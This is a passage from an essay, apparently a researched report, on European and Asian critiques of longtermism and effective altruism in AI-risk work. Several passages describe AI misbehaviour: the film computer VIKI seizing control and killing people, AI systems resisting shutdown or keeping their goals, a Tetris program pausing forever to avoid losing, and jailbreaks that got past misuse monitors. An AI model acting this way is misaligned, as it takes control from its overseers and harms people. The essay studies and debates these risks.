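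It is harder to say how much would be lost. Wenzlhuemer draws on the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that longtermists need the risk of extinction to be high now and very low later. Bostrom's calculation, for example, assumed that humanity would last another ten million centuries. If the risk instead stayed at 10% in every century, humanity could expect to last about ten centuries. At 10⁹ lives per century, the future would then hold 10¹⁰ lives, and reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸, as in Bostrom's example, would be worth 100 lives instead of a hundred million.

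One answer is that AI is a special case. The danger may be concentrated in the years when people first build very capable systems, and safe systems might then help control other risks. Wenzlhuemer reports that Thorstad isn't convinced by the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall, which are growing human wisdom, economic growth and the settlement of space.

This dispute matters more for longtermism than for AI policy. About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the risk that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, however long humanity lasts afterwards. Dupuy's objection also applies to the case for protecting people alive today, because Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis relies on Ord's estimates too. If we can't put a probability on an AI catastrophe, their $1.27 trillion has no better foundation than Bostrom's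 hundred million lives. But an unknown probability could be high, so neither Dupuy nor Wenzlhuemer gives us a reason to think we are safe.

### Announcing a disaster in order to prevent it

Instead of calculating probabilities, Dupuy proposes what he calls enlightened doomsaying. He thinks we fail to prevent catastrophes because we don't believe what we already know, and more information won't change that. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* illustrates this with a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah has warned of the flood for years, but nobody listens. He puts on mourning clothes and tells the crowd that he is grieving for them, because they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

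Dupuy thinks that a mere possibility won't move people when they can hardly imagine the disaster. He wants us to picture the catastrophe as part of a fixed future, look back at the present from the time after it, and then act. An ordinary warning, by contrast, describes what will happen if people don't change their plans. If drivers stay at home because the French traffic service Bison futé forecast jams, nobody says the forecast was wrong.

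A successful warning prevents the disaster, which means the disaster was never part of the future. Dupuy looks for a solution to this problem in French economic planning. The planners published a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to act on it, so publishing it helped to make it come true. A forecast of certain catastrophe can't work this way, because people who believed it would prevent the catastrophe. A forecast of certain safety wouldn't work either, because it wouldn't frighten anyone into acting.

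Dupuy therefore proposes a fixed future that includes the catastrophe only as an accident, with a tiny weight ε. Fear of the accident protects us, so safety has a weight of 1 − ε, but only as long as ε is greater than zero. His example is the Cold War, when the world came close to nuclear war dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, concluded that we had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may also have protected us by keeping people afraid.

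Dupuy does not want people to think that disaster is certain. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), he calls this idea absurd, though some French "collapsologists" credit it to him. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that globalised society was certain to collapse around 2030. Dupuy thinks such predictions paralyse people and make the disaster more likely, much as blind optimism does.

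Dupuy's theory also explains why he thinks expected value is the wrong tool. To calculate it, we divide probability between separate possible futures, some with the catastrophe and some without. Dupuy's fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, so there are no separate futures to divide the probability between. He hasn't been entirely consistent about this. In the 2005 paper he calls ε a probability, though one that behaves as in quantum mechanics, while in the 2020 article he says that we can't assign probabilities to such a future at all.

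A longtermist can answer that doomsaying might motivate people but can't help them choose which risks to address. A government with $10 billion to spend could picture an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war as equally real parts of the future, but it would still need to know which was most likely and where the money would do the most good. Dupuy's psychological claim, that people prepare better for a disaster when they imagine it has already happened, is more useful. It doesn't depend on his theory of time, and an experiment could test it.

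These objections don't count against working on AI risk. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2004), Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum recall the mathematician John von Neumann's prediction that the builder of automata would one day be as helpless before his creation as we are before complex natural phenomena.

### Can one person's gain make up for another's loss?

The German philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin rejects the other half of the calculation, in which longtermists add up the value of different people's lives. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022), in *Digital Humanism*, discuss VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot*, which decides to take away people's freedom and kill some of them so that humanity will survive. They think VIKI applies utilitarianism correctly and that the result shows what is wrong with the theory. Their argument has the following structure:

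1. Each person has only one life to live, so a benefit to one person can't make up for a harm to another.
2. Consequentialist theories judge actions only by their results, so they allow benefits to some people to outweigh harms to others.
3. So we should reject consequentialist theories, whatever they try to maximise.

They give several everyday examples. Doctors must try to save an injured motorcyclist even if his organs could save several other patients. A judge may not convict an innocent person to deter a large number of crimes. Nobody may move into my home against my will, however much more they would gain than I would lose. I may work hard for two years to have a better life later, because the sacrifice and the benefit are both mine, and I may choose to give something up for someone else. But I may not force another person to make such a sacrifice. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld take the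 underlying idea, the "separateness of persons", from the American philosopher John Rawls.

Longtermists have a strong reply to this. Greaves and MacAskill's argument excludes actions that break a serious moral constraint, and donating to AI safety is not like taking someone's organs to save others. The separateness of persons also gives no guidance on what to do when no one has a prior claim. If a health ministry can buy either a vaccine that will save ten people or one that will save fifty, it wrongs nobody by choosing the fifty, and ignoring the numbers would be strange. Much of the spending that longtermists recommend involves choices like this.

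The objection is stronger when longtermists recommend coercion. Wenzlhuemer cites a 2019 paper in which Bostrom suggests that guarding against technologies that would let almost anyone build a weapon of mass destruction might require preventive policing and global surveillance. In *Longtermism and Medical Ethics*, a 2026 conference paper from Münster, Pöld lists the neglect of living people's rights among the recognised problems with longtermism. Longtermists can avoid this problem by treating those rights as firm limits, but then they have to accept that some things matter more than the far future.

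This argument also gives people a reason to worry about AI. VIKI is the kind of powerful system safety researchers fear, one that pursues the goal its makers gave it by means they would never have accepted. And if benefits to some can't justify harms to others, it is wrong for AI companies to expose everyone to a serious risk of death in return for a chance of great benefits. In Bostrom's 2026 model, launching superintelligence can raise people's life expectancy even if it is very likely to kill everyone. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's principle would forbid a company to take that gamble on anyone's behalf, though it might allow a person to accept it for herself.

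### A duty to keep humanity in existence

Hans Jonas shows that a philosopher can give extinction great weight without trying to maximise anything. A German philosopher who studied at Marburg alongside Anders and Hannah Arendt, he set out an ethics for the technological age in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Gillouard (2020), in *L’éthique en temps de catastrophe*, discusses him together with Dupuy as a thinker of ecological catastrophe, so he is not an obvious ally for someone worried about AI. But his argument, partly as Dupuy summarises it, applies to any sufficiently dangerous technology:

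1. Humanity ought to go on existing.
2. Our technologies can now have consequences large enough to threaten its existence.
3. When so much is at stake, we must try to foresee the consequences of our choices and let them guide us.
4. So we must not use technology in ways that put humanity's existence at risk.

Like longtermists, Jonas believes that the future should be a major moral concern. But longtermists also hold that extinction is worse the more people it prevents from living, and Jonas's argument doesn't include that premise. For example, one policy might lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, while another might leave the risk at 10% but raise from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ the number of people who will live if we survive. Someone who holds only that humanity should continue would choose the first policy, but someone who maximises expected lives must choose the second, because it adds about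 9 × 10²³ lives in expectation and the first saves 10¹⁴.

Dupuy moves further from longtermism by denying that we owe this duty to future generations. He calls them "anonymous beings whose existence is purely potential" and doubts that we could take a personal interest in their happiness. He argues that we owe the duty to ourselves, because if humanity ended, everything people had ever done would lose its meaning. This reason is closer to Ord's appeal to what earlier generations did for us than to Bostrom's calculations about future lives.

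Dupuy may be too doubtful of our interest in future people, since participants in Law and colleagues' five-country experiment gave future people a share of their moral concern. But they gave up nothing by doing so, so this is only weak evidence against him.

A longtermist can ask Jonas's followers how much the duty could require us to spend. Suppose a precaution costs a trillion dollars and lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If the duty is absolute, we have to pay, which is the fanaticism that people dislike in longtermism. If the cost can outweigh the duty, we need a way to compare them, and the obvious way is to consider how likely the disaster is and how many people it would affect. Jonas's followers could instead limit the duty to credible threats, but people would still disagree about whether AI is one.

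Dupuy reports that Jonas saw another difficulty, which is that powerful technologies oblige us to foresee their effects but set off processes too complex for us to do so. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, the duty to foresee may not hold. Longtermists have a similar problem and usually respond by estimating these effects as well as they can.

These philosophers also disagree about consequentialism. Dupuy takes Jonas's reasoning to mean that we must be consequentialists when the stakes are high, whereas Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reject consequentialism in every form. A researcher who accepts Jonas's premises and thinks AI could end humanity has a strong reason to work on preventing that, even without a view on how many people might one day live in space.

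### Power, capital and the climate

Other critics are less interested in the logic of longtermism than in whom it benefits. Fritz (2023), in *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay from the University of Arts and Design in Karlsruhe, and Wenzlhuemer both make versions of this argument:

1. Longtermists rank problems by their effects on the far future, so a disaster that humanity survives counts for little.
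2. A small network of philosophers, technologists and rich donors, mostly in Oxford and San Francisco, decides on the rankings.
3. Those who suffer most from problems that rank low, such as climate change and poverty, have no say.
4. So longtermism helps to preserve the power of people who already have it.

Both critics quote longtermists to support the first premise. Bostrom wrote that from a cosmic perspective the two world wars, AIDS and Chernobyl were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries are more innovative and productive, which gives them more influence on the future.

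Fritz thinks that longtermists treat injustice as a question of where to invest capital, and so never ask whether the economic system needs to change. He also objects that they dismiss climate change because it probably won't kill everyone, although the evidence for it is far better than the evidence for a catastrophe caused by AI. In *The Threat of Longtermism* (2023), published in a Slovak philosophy journal, Hicks and Janus likewise ask whether ecological catastrophe should count as an existential risk.

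Fritz's essay is less reliable on the numbers. He reports that Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, suppose that $1 billion could lower it by 1%, and conclude that $100 would save a trillion lives. With their figure of 10²⁴ future people, those numbers give ten billion lives per $100. The answer is a trillion only if 0.001% is how much the spending lowers the risk, not the risk itself. His main criticism of the calculation still applies, since either result depends mostly on the enormous number of future people.

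The essay also connects longtermism to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for humanity's effort to transcend itself, regarded the search for a eugenic policy as urgent. Bostrom later listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children, among the existential risks, though he expected technology to make this unimportant. Wenzlhuemer similarly cites Gebru and Torres's account of longtermism as one of the TESCREAL ideologies. The American philosopher Alice Crary traces longtermism to Silicon Valley in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026).

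Wenzlhuemer worries that longtermism now shapes AI products as well. His example is Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. Its main author, Amanda Askell, has published philosophical work on longtermism, and MacAskill gave detailed feedback on the document. Wenzlhuemer finds that it describes catastrophic risks in detail but has no equally developed account of the wellbeing of people alive now. He acknowledges that Askell is an awkward example of longtermist influence, because her own work contains some of the best arguments for concentrating on near-term effects.

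A longtermist can reply that who funds an idea, or who held earlier versions of it, doesn't show whether it is true. Huxley's views about eugenics have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control. It also doesn't follow that longtermism protects the powerful, because an AI catastrophe would kill poor people too, and preventing one may require governments to restrict some of the richest companies in the world. And not all effective altruists neglect poverty. In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents rated global health as highly as AI risk, and Fritz himself ends with a passage in which Ord condemns moral theories that don't give global poverty a central place.

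Beckstead's conclusion is harder to answer. He was comparing the effects of saving different lives, not their worth, but a ranking based on influence still tends to favour people who already have a lot of it. Longtermists who want to avoid his conclusion must either deny that rich countries have more influence on the distant future or accept that fairness can outweigh such influence. Longtermists can also try to share decisions more widely. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who still consider themselves longtermists, have called for more democratic decisions about existential risk, and Fritz endorses their call.

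Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, shares many of these political concerns but does not criticize longtermism in the interview *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren* (Hulstaert, 2026). He objects that a few billionaires largely determine our future without democratic control, and mentions a video in which OpenAI's Sam Altman imagines selling AI by the meter, like water or electricity. He also fears that AI will weaken democracy by making it harder for citizens to know what is true, and that people will hand more and more decisions to machines.

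Coeckelbergh uses the word "technofascism" for the way new technologies strengthen surveillance, propaganda and hostility between groups. He says he chose it to wake people up, and in this he resembles Dupuy's prophet of doom. Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that the greatest risks of AI seem abstract at first, as those of climate change did, but are approaching faster than we think. He also sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and has criticised it for not covering military uses. Someone with these views could support strict control of AI companies without thinking about the far future.

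If the political critics are right, we should be more careful about who sets priorities and who pays for research, and a researcher in Munich would have good reason to refuse a longtermist donor's money. But their criticism gives us no reason to think that AI is safe.

### Can software have goals of its own?

Doubts about superintelligence are different, because if they are justified there may be no catastrophe to prevent. Nida-Rümelin calls his position digital humanism, and *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* centres on a critique of both "strong" and "weak" AI, roughly the claims that a computer could have a mind and that it could simulate everything a mind does. In *What is digital humanism and what does it mean*, the Bavarian research institute bidt warns against treating ChatGPT as if it understood our questions. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld similarly argue that VIKI can't think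 morally because it is only a software system.

They do not set out an argument against AI risk on this basis, but a sceptic could construct one:

1. An AI system could seize power only if it had goals of its own and understood what it was doing.
2. Software has neither goals nor understanding.
3. So no AI system will seize power, though people might use one to do so.

Researchers in Fribourg and Karlsruhe have found that some academic papers about AI risk do rely on ideas like these. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases in September 2024 for peer-reviewed articles in English, found 233, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about existential risk from AI. They report bold claims with little support, speculative calculations, and frequent comparisons between machines and people. One article dates the long-term danger from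 when AI becomes conscious of itself. Another predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality.

Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and governments use AI. Their criticism of the articles seems fair, but they excluded books, blogs and other work without peer review, which they acknowledge dominates the debate. Weak arguments in journals therefore don't show that the best arguments are weak.

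The mathematician Olle Häggström, of Chalmers University in Gothenburg, is one of the main defenders in Scandinavia of taking the risk seriously, and his version of the argument doesn't require AI to be conscious. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which he co-wrote, sets out the two ideas his argument relies on. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different systems share some aims, including surviving, improving themselves and keeping their goals unchanged.

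In this argument, a system's "goal" is only whatever its behaviour tends to bring about. The program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing didn't need to fear defeat or understand what a game is. If a much more capable system behaved as though it wanted to stay switched on, engineers would find it just as hard to stop whether or not it really wanted anything. This reply refutes the sceptic's first premise, so the sceptic would have to show that software can't even behave this way.

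Häggström and his co-authors think the theory is open to question, though they call it "pretty much [the] only game in town" for making decent guesses about what an advanced AI would want. They distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong version, intelligence and goals can combine freely in any environment, while in the weak version, almost any combination is possible in at least one environment. As the paper's title indicates, an AI might have reason to change its own goals, which could make the strong version false. For example, an AI that depended on others who refused to cooperate with anything hostile might do better by giving up a hostile goal. The weak version can still be true in such cases, but it doesn't show that we are in danger, because our world might not be one where a highly intelligent AI can keep a harmful goal.

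The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a related problem in 2021, asking whether one can believe in both orthogonality and existential risk from AI. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving a given goal, from general intelligence. A system with only instrumental intelligence could have any goal but might not be able to outwit humanity, while a system with general intelligence might outwit us but could perhaps also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. Häggström responded in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

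Defenders of the standard argument can reply that an agent able to question its goal may still keep it. A fraudster, for example, may understand why fraud is wrong and carry on because he wants the money.

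## Which Europeans work on AI risk while rejecting longtermism?

Some European organisations have rejected longtermism by name, and some Europeans work full-time on preventing an AI catastrophe, but few clearly do both. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how companies and governments use algorithms, rejects longtermism and works mainly on present harms. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, has called longtermism a flawed philosophy. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris works on catastrophic risks and generally leaves longtermism out of its arguments, but does not reject it. The mathematician and YouTuber Lê Nguyên Hoang used effective-altruist arguments to direct attention to AI systems already in use.

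The table shows what each of them does with the five parts of the effective-altruist case.

| | AI could be catastrophic | Doing good impartially | Weight of the far future | Acting on tiny probabilities | The movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | Partly accepts | Objects to impartial calculation | Future people matter but shouldn't dominate | Rejects | Rejects |
| Centre for European Policy Studies | Doubts | Doesn't discuss | Rejects | Rejects | Mentions in passing |
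| CeSIA | Accepts | Doesn't discuss | Rarely mentions, though its director defends a narrow version | Doesn't rely on it | Takes its money and recruits from it |
| Hoang, around 2020 | Accepts | Seems to accept | Doesn't discuss | Doesn't discuss | Took part in its debates |

### AlgorithmWatch's four objections

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but won't treat artificial general intelligence as the only thing that matters. They accept the moral claim that future people count and that we should try to leave them a decent world. What they reject is the "problematic intellectual apparatus" that longtermists have built around it. They give these reasons, in this order:

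1. Technological determinism: many people in AI talk as if superintelligence is bound to arrive, so the debate is about how to align it with human values and nobody asks whether we want it or who should build it.
2. False precision: estimates of AI risk are personal judgments, but multiplying them together makes them look like measurements.
3. The illusion of neutrality: almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, so putting it first seems uncontroversial. But a method that needs numbers favours harms that people can count over dignity and justice.
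4. Influence: longtermists worry about risks that don't threaten AI companies' profits, and effective altruists' money and staff have reached the people who write policy.

The charge of determinism fits Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build general AI. It fits longtermists less well. Loi and colleagues quote MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse were forecasting what will happen if nobody intervenes. Loi and colleagues also cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article demanding that everyone shut down AI development as a pessimistic kind of determinism, but he would have little reason to demand this if he thought nobody could stop it.

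Loi and colleagues' case against false precision overlaps with Dupuy's, but they add that human rights violations could weaken democracy, weak democracies could fail to cooperate, and states that can't cooperate might fail to deal with an existential threat. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is hard to model. They concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

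This argument has a problem, because "about as plausible" is itself a personal judgment of probability. A long chain of causes may also get less attention because it really is less likely. If each of the three steps had a 30% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three happening would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. But there may be many such chains, and the early steps are bad even if the last one never happens.

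Longtermists have also paid more attention to these dangers lately. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) gives her impression that they have shifted significantly over the last few years towards AI risks other than extinction, though she isn't sure how much of the shift reflects good reasons and how much is social. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay on the movement's future, urges effective altruists to work on the concentration of power and on AI systems that persuade people. AlgorithmWatch worries about both. Loi and colleagues write that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as longtermist methods dominate, but this seems too pessimistic if the two sides increasingly fear the same things.

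The objection about neutrality is their best one, at least against strong longtermism, which lets even a small risk of extinction outweigh harms that affect only the present. Greaves and MacAskill's argument allows people to neglect rights for the sake of the future, though not to violate them. A foundation with €1 million could pay for an investigation into discrimination by hiring software or for research on keeping AI under control. Neither grant would wrong anybody, yet a strong longtermist would almost always choose the research. Someone who counts only people alive today might choose it too, but would have to compare the two grants first.

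Loi and colleagues argue that longtermism appeals to companies because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and irrelevant if it doesn't, since everyone would be dead. They leave out that governments might believe the warnings and restrict the companies first, which could cost investors a great deal.

They have better evidence that the movement has influence. A fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed a policy adviser with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that effective altruists had access, but not what they did with it. Broi's *Effective Altruism* (2026), an article in the French foresight journal Futuribles, also finds that the movement can in some areas "direct financial flows, structure priorities and influence research agendas". But it describes the movement's members as extremely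 varied, so it is risky to attribute one set of interests to them all. Loi and colleagues wrote that the two philosophies fitted well with political activity allied to Silicon Valley, "especially from the current US administration", but a year later the same administration was attacking effective altruists for spreading fear of AI.

Some academic research supports the suspicion that numbers give the movement authority. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott study how effective altruists categorise, rank and measure causes, and argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how the movement justifies its giving. This helps to explain why officials might take the rankings more seriously than the evidence deserves, though it doesn't show that the rankings are wrong.

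AlgorithmWatch proposes instead to start from rights and involve the people AI affects. It is developing methods for assessing AI's effect on fundamental rights, and is willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative tools if they don't displace concerns for justice and autonomy. In one project, it examined how language models handled German and Swiss elections and found that safeguards against misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates.

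### A flawed philosophy, or a false alarm?

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) published *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) a few weeks after EU negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law. CEPS worried that fear of superintelligence was spreading among decision makers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had mentioned the risk of extinction in a 2023 speech, and CEPS was relieved that the Act didn't mention it.

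The article's main objection is about discounting, or giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Governments discount because of inflation, because the money could be used for something else, and because the expected benefit may never arrive. According to CEPS, longtermists essentially want a discount rate of zero, so they can't weigh one goal against another.

This misdescribes what most longtermists believe. They object to counting someone's wellbeing for less merely because she lives later, and their expected-value calculations already allow for benefits that may never arrive. The remaining disagreement is still large. If we discounted wellbeing at just 1% a year, one life today would count as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). At that rate, most of the value in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation would disappear.

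Discounting reduces the weight of a danger much less when the danger is close. Shulman and Thornley's precautions were still worth their cost after discounting at 7% a year. CEPS repeatedly places the threat from superintelligence in the very far future, which seems to confuse when a catastrophe would happen with when most of the lives it prevented would have been lived. Longtermists think most of the people an AI catastrophe would prevent from living would be born in the far future, but many expect the catastrophe itself, if it comes, within decades.

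CEPS makes two other criticisms. The first is that longtermists overlook threats such as climate change and pandemics, which AI might help prevent. Longtermists do tend to rank climate change low, but pandemics are among their main concerns. The point about AI's possible benefits is stronger. If AI lowered the risk of a deadly pandemic by more than it added in risks of its own, delaying it would make extinction more likely. CEPS doesn't try to compare these two effects.

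The other criticism is that longtermists care only about the survival of the species, whereas people also need education, good jobs, wellbeing and healthy ecosystems. Longtermists could answer that they want the future to be good as well as long. But CEPS is right that governments have several goals, and a rule that always puts one of them first would be a poor guide to a national budget.

In the article, CEPS mainly rejects the longtermist justification for working on AI risk. It accepts that long-term thinking and preventing risks aren't bad in themselves. It also questions whether a rogue superintelligence is the most likely disaster and notes that it may never happen, but it gives no argument that the probability is low. An official could agree with everything CEPS says about discounting and still want to know whether AI companies can control their systems.

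CEPS also claims that longtermists want "the opposite of an AI Act", which later events make hard to defend. CeSIA, which receives money from funders close to effective altruism, contributed to the Code of Practice that sets out the Act's rules in detail. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is an official evaluator for the code on the risk that AI will manipulate people, according to Segerie's CV (2026).

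### Working on catastrophe without mentioning the year 3000

According to CeSIA's page on Manifund, a website for funding projects, the French association EffiSciences set up the centre in 2024. It had eight employees when it announced its launch. They taught accredited courses on AI safety at the École normale supérieure, France's most prestigious university for mathematics, and advised French YouTubers, one of whom made a video that three million people watched.

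The staff write that they try to show people failures that have already happened and avoid "theoretical stuff like the orthogonality thesis". Their main technical project at launch tested the software that monitors language models for misuse. Each monitoring system did badly on at least one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules), with detection rates falling below 34.2%. AlgorithmWatch also looked for and found gaps in the safeguards around language models in its work on regional candidates, though its concern was elections rather than catastrophe.

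In 2026 the centre advertised jobs on the effective altruism forum with an argument from financial history. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026) recalls a speech that Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave to central bankers in 2005. Rajan warned that even the inventors of new financial products no longer fully understood their risks, that risk had moved to institutions outside the regulators' view, and that bankers' pay rewarded short-term results. Comparing AI companies to banks requires no view about future generations, but it does require the analogy to hold, and governments have seen many banking crises but no AI takeover.

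The centre depends on the movement in other ways. Its early funders included Longview Philanthropy and the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, both with close ties to effective altruism. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the ML4Good bootcamps, which the founders started. The staff also write about maximising their "counterfactual impact", meaning they look for work nobody else would do, much as effective altruists look for neglected causes.

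Segerie uses the same kind of accounting in his comments on the effective altruism forum, where he posts as Charbel Raphael. He cites an assessment that followed 340 people who had attended ML4Good's bootcamps, about 186 of whom now work in AI safety. By the participants' estimates, about half of this work wouldn't exist without the bootcamps, at a cost of £9,000 for each additional full-time worker. Participants may overstate the effect of a course they enjoyed, but few French charities would think to calculate such a figure. The centre has kept much of the movement's method but says little about the far future, unlike AlgorithmWatch, which rejects the method but shares the concern for future people.

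Segerie has also defended a version of longtermism. He was answering someone who thinks we are clueless about the far future, because nobody can tell whether space settlement or digital minds would make it better or worse. His argument goes like this:

1. We can reduce the probability of extinction without predicting everything that will happen afterwards.
2. Extinction would end every later chance to correct our mistakes.
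3. Survival keeps those chances open.
4. So we have a reason to prevent extinction even if we can't say how good the future will be.

Segerie offers this argument tentatively, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of how many people will ever live. Someone who cares only about the next two generations could accept it, because those generations will also need to correct our mistakes. But survival keeps our options open only if the survivors are free to use them. If a dictator used AI to hold power forever, humanity would survive with few options left, so the argument gives equally good reasons to worry about concentrated power. It also assumes that the probability of extinction can be measured, which Dupuy would deny.

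The centre's policy work relies even less on expected value. Segerie initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which twelve Nobel laureates have endorsed and which reached the UN Security Council. A red line is a limit that nobody may cross whatever the benefits, so it should appeal to people who think about AI in terms of rights. People setting red lines still have to decide which dangers are serious enough to need one.

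In its French newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA describes itself as an independent think tank for preventing major risks from AI. The description doesn't mention effective altruism. The omission may be tactical, but the name would probably mean little to most French readers anyway. Broi's article presents the movement as still little known but gaining an audience in technology and some other circles.

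Accounts from researchers in Germany, the Netherlands or Central Europe of whether the effective altruist label has helped or hurt them are hard to find. Some people there probably first heard of the movement from its opponents. In April 2026 a Dutch research programme on technology ethics held a public event where Crary spoke about how philosophers give "ideological cover to big AI". But she is American, and one talk is little evidence of how Dutch researchers treat applicants who list effective altruism on their CVs.

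### The same premises applied to YouTube

Hoang shows that effective-altruist reasoning can lead someone to focus on the present-day systems that AlgorithmWatch cares about. In comments on the movement's forum around 2020, Hoang gave three "classical EA" arguments for taking seriously the recommender systems that choose what people see on YouTube or Facebook.

Hoang began with the orthogonality thesis. If an AI system can be dangerous whatever its purpose, a recommender's simple task doesn't make it harmless. At the time, companies had spent far more on recommenders than on the language model GPT-3, so Hoang thought recommenders might be the most sophisticated maximising systems in existence and might remain so. He then borrowed Yudkowsky's warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Nobody can view even a tiny part of what YouTube's algorithm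 learns from, since users upload 500 hours of video every minute.

Hoang's last argument used the idea of a risk factor, which he took from a book by Ord, a longtermist. A risk factor does not itself destroy humanity but makes other disasters harder to prevent. He argued that if recommenders keep billions of people busy with political scandals during a pandemic, fewer of them will deal with the pandemic. This is close to the chain of causes that AlgorithmWatch accuses longtermists of ignoring.

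The argument from sophistication has weakened because the industry has since shifted its money to language models, which are now its most capable systems. The argument about attention doesn't depend on which system is the most advanced, but it is hard to test. Hoang cited an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the positive or negative posts from users' feeds, and those users' own posts changed slightly. He also admitted that the effect of recommenders is very hard to quantify.

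Hoang thought that academics and companies neglected AI alignment in general, and that effective altruists neglected its short-term side. He was therefore criticising the movement by its own standards of scale and neglectedness. He also changed the title of a book on AI after effective altruists on a forum persuaded him to. None of this is a rejection of longtermism, and his comments from around 2020 may not reflect his present opinion.

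### Dismissing the danger itself

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, rejects much more than longtermism. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman proposed an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and said that true superintelligence could be a couple of years away. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just published an essay warning about dangerous AI systems and biological weapons. Mensch replied that such warnings are often "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*.

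At the summit, Mensch emphasised the danger that a few technology giants would gain too much power. He urged countries to build their own AI infrastructure, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory's (2026) summary of his remarks. In September, he told CNBC that the American safety debate was covering for his rivals' negligence and that Mistral would not slow down, Constantin (2026) reports in *A cover for the negligence*.

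Mensch has an obvious commercial interest in this position. Mistral competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, international controls could slow it, and a government that wants to depend less on American companies is a likely customer. Altman and Amodei have interests too, since strict rules might be easier for a large company to meet than for a small one. Neither side's interests are enough to establish how dangerous the technology is. The accusation of negligence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a distraction, because a company can be negligent only about something that could cause harm.

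AlgorithmWatch and Mensch both complain that talk of superintelligence serves American companies, but they draw very different conclusions. AlgorithmWatch wants to hold AI companies to account now, which would include Mistral. Mistral has at least discussed the subject with people who disagree, at CeSIA's round tables.

Some sceptics in Paris have no AI models to sell. Michael I. Jordan, an American pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, told the newspaper Libération that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he says the idea isn't absurd but is very harmful when it dominates public debate. He attributes the alarm to naive young employees of AI companies, many of them from philosophy or the humanities. He says that researchers don't share it, but published researchers' answers to AI Impacts' survey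 suggest otherwise.

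## How have researchers in China, Japan and India responded?

Several leading AI scientists in China have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. They mostly appeal to human control and international cooperation, and one of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also draws on Confucian ideas of harmony. Few of their published reasons are longtermist, but this doesn't show that they dislike longtermism, because effective altruists deliberately avoided promoting their ideas widely in Chinese.

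### Should effective altruists translate their ideas into Chinese?

The best-known argument for caution comes from Benjamin Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, speaks basic Chinese and had lived in the country for almost a year. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. First impressions of a movement are hard to change. Many people still thought that 80,000 Hours mainly told graduates to earn a lot and give it away, although its staff had repeatedly said otherwise.
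2. A first translation into a very different language and culture will probably give a wrong impression.
3. In China, a wrong impression could also lead to government censorship.
4. So effective altruists should wait until they have excellent writers who know both the ideas and the culture.

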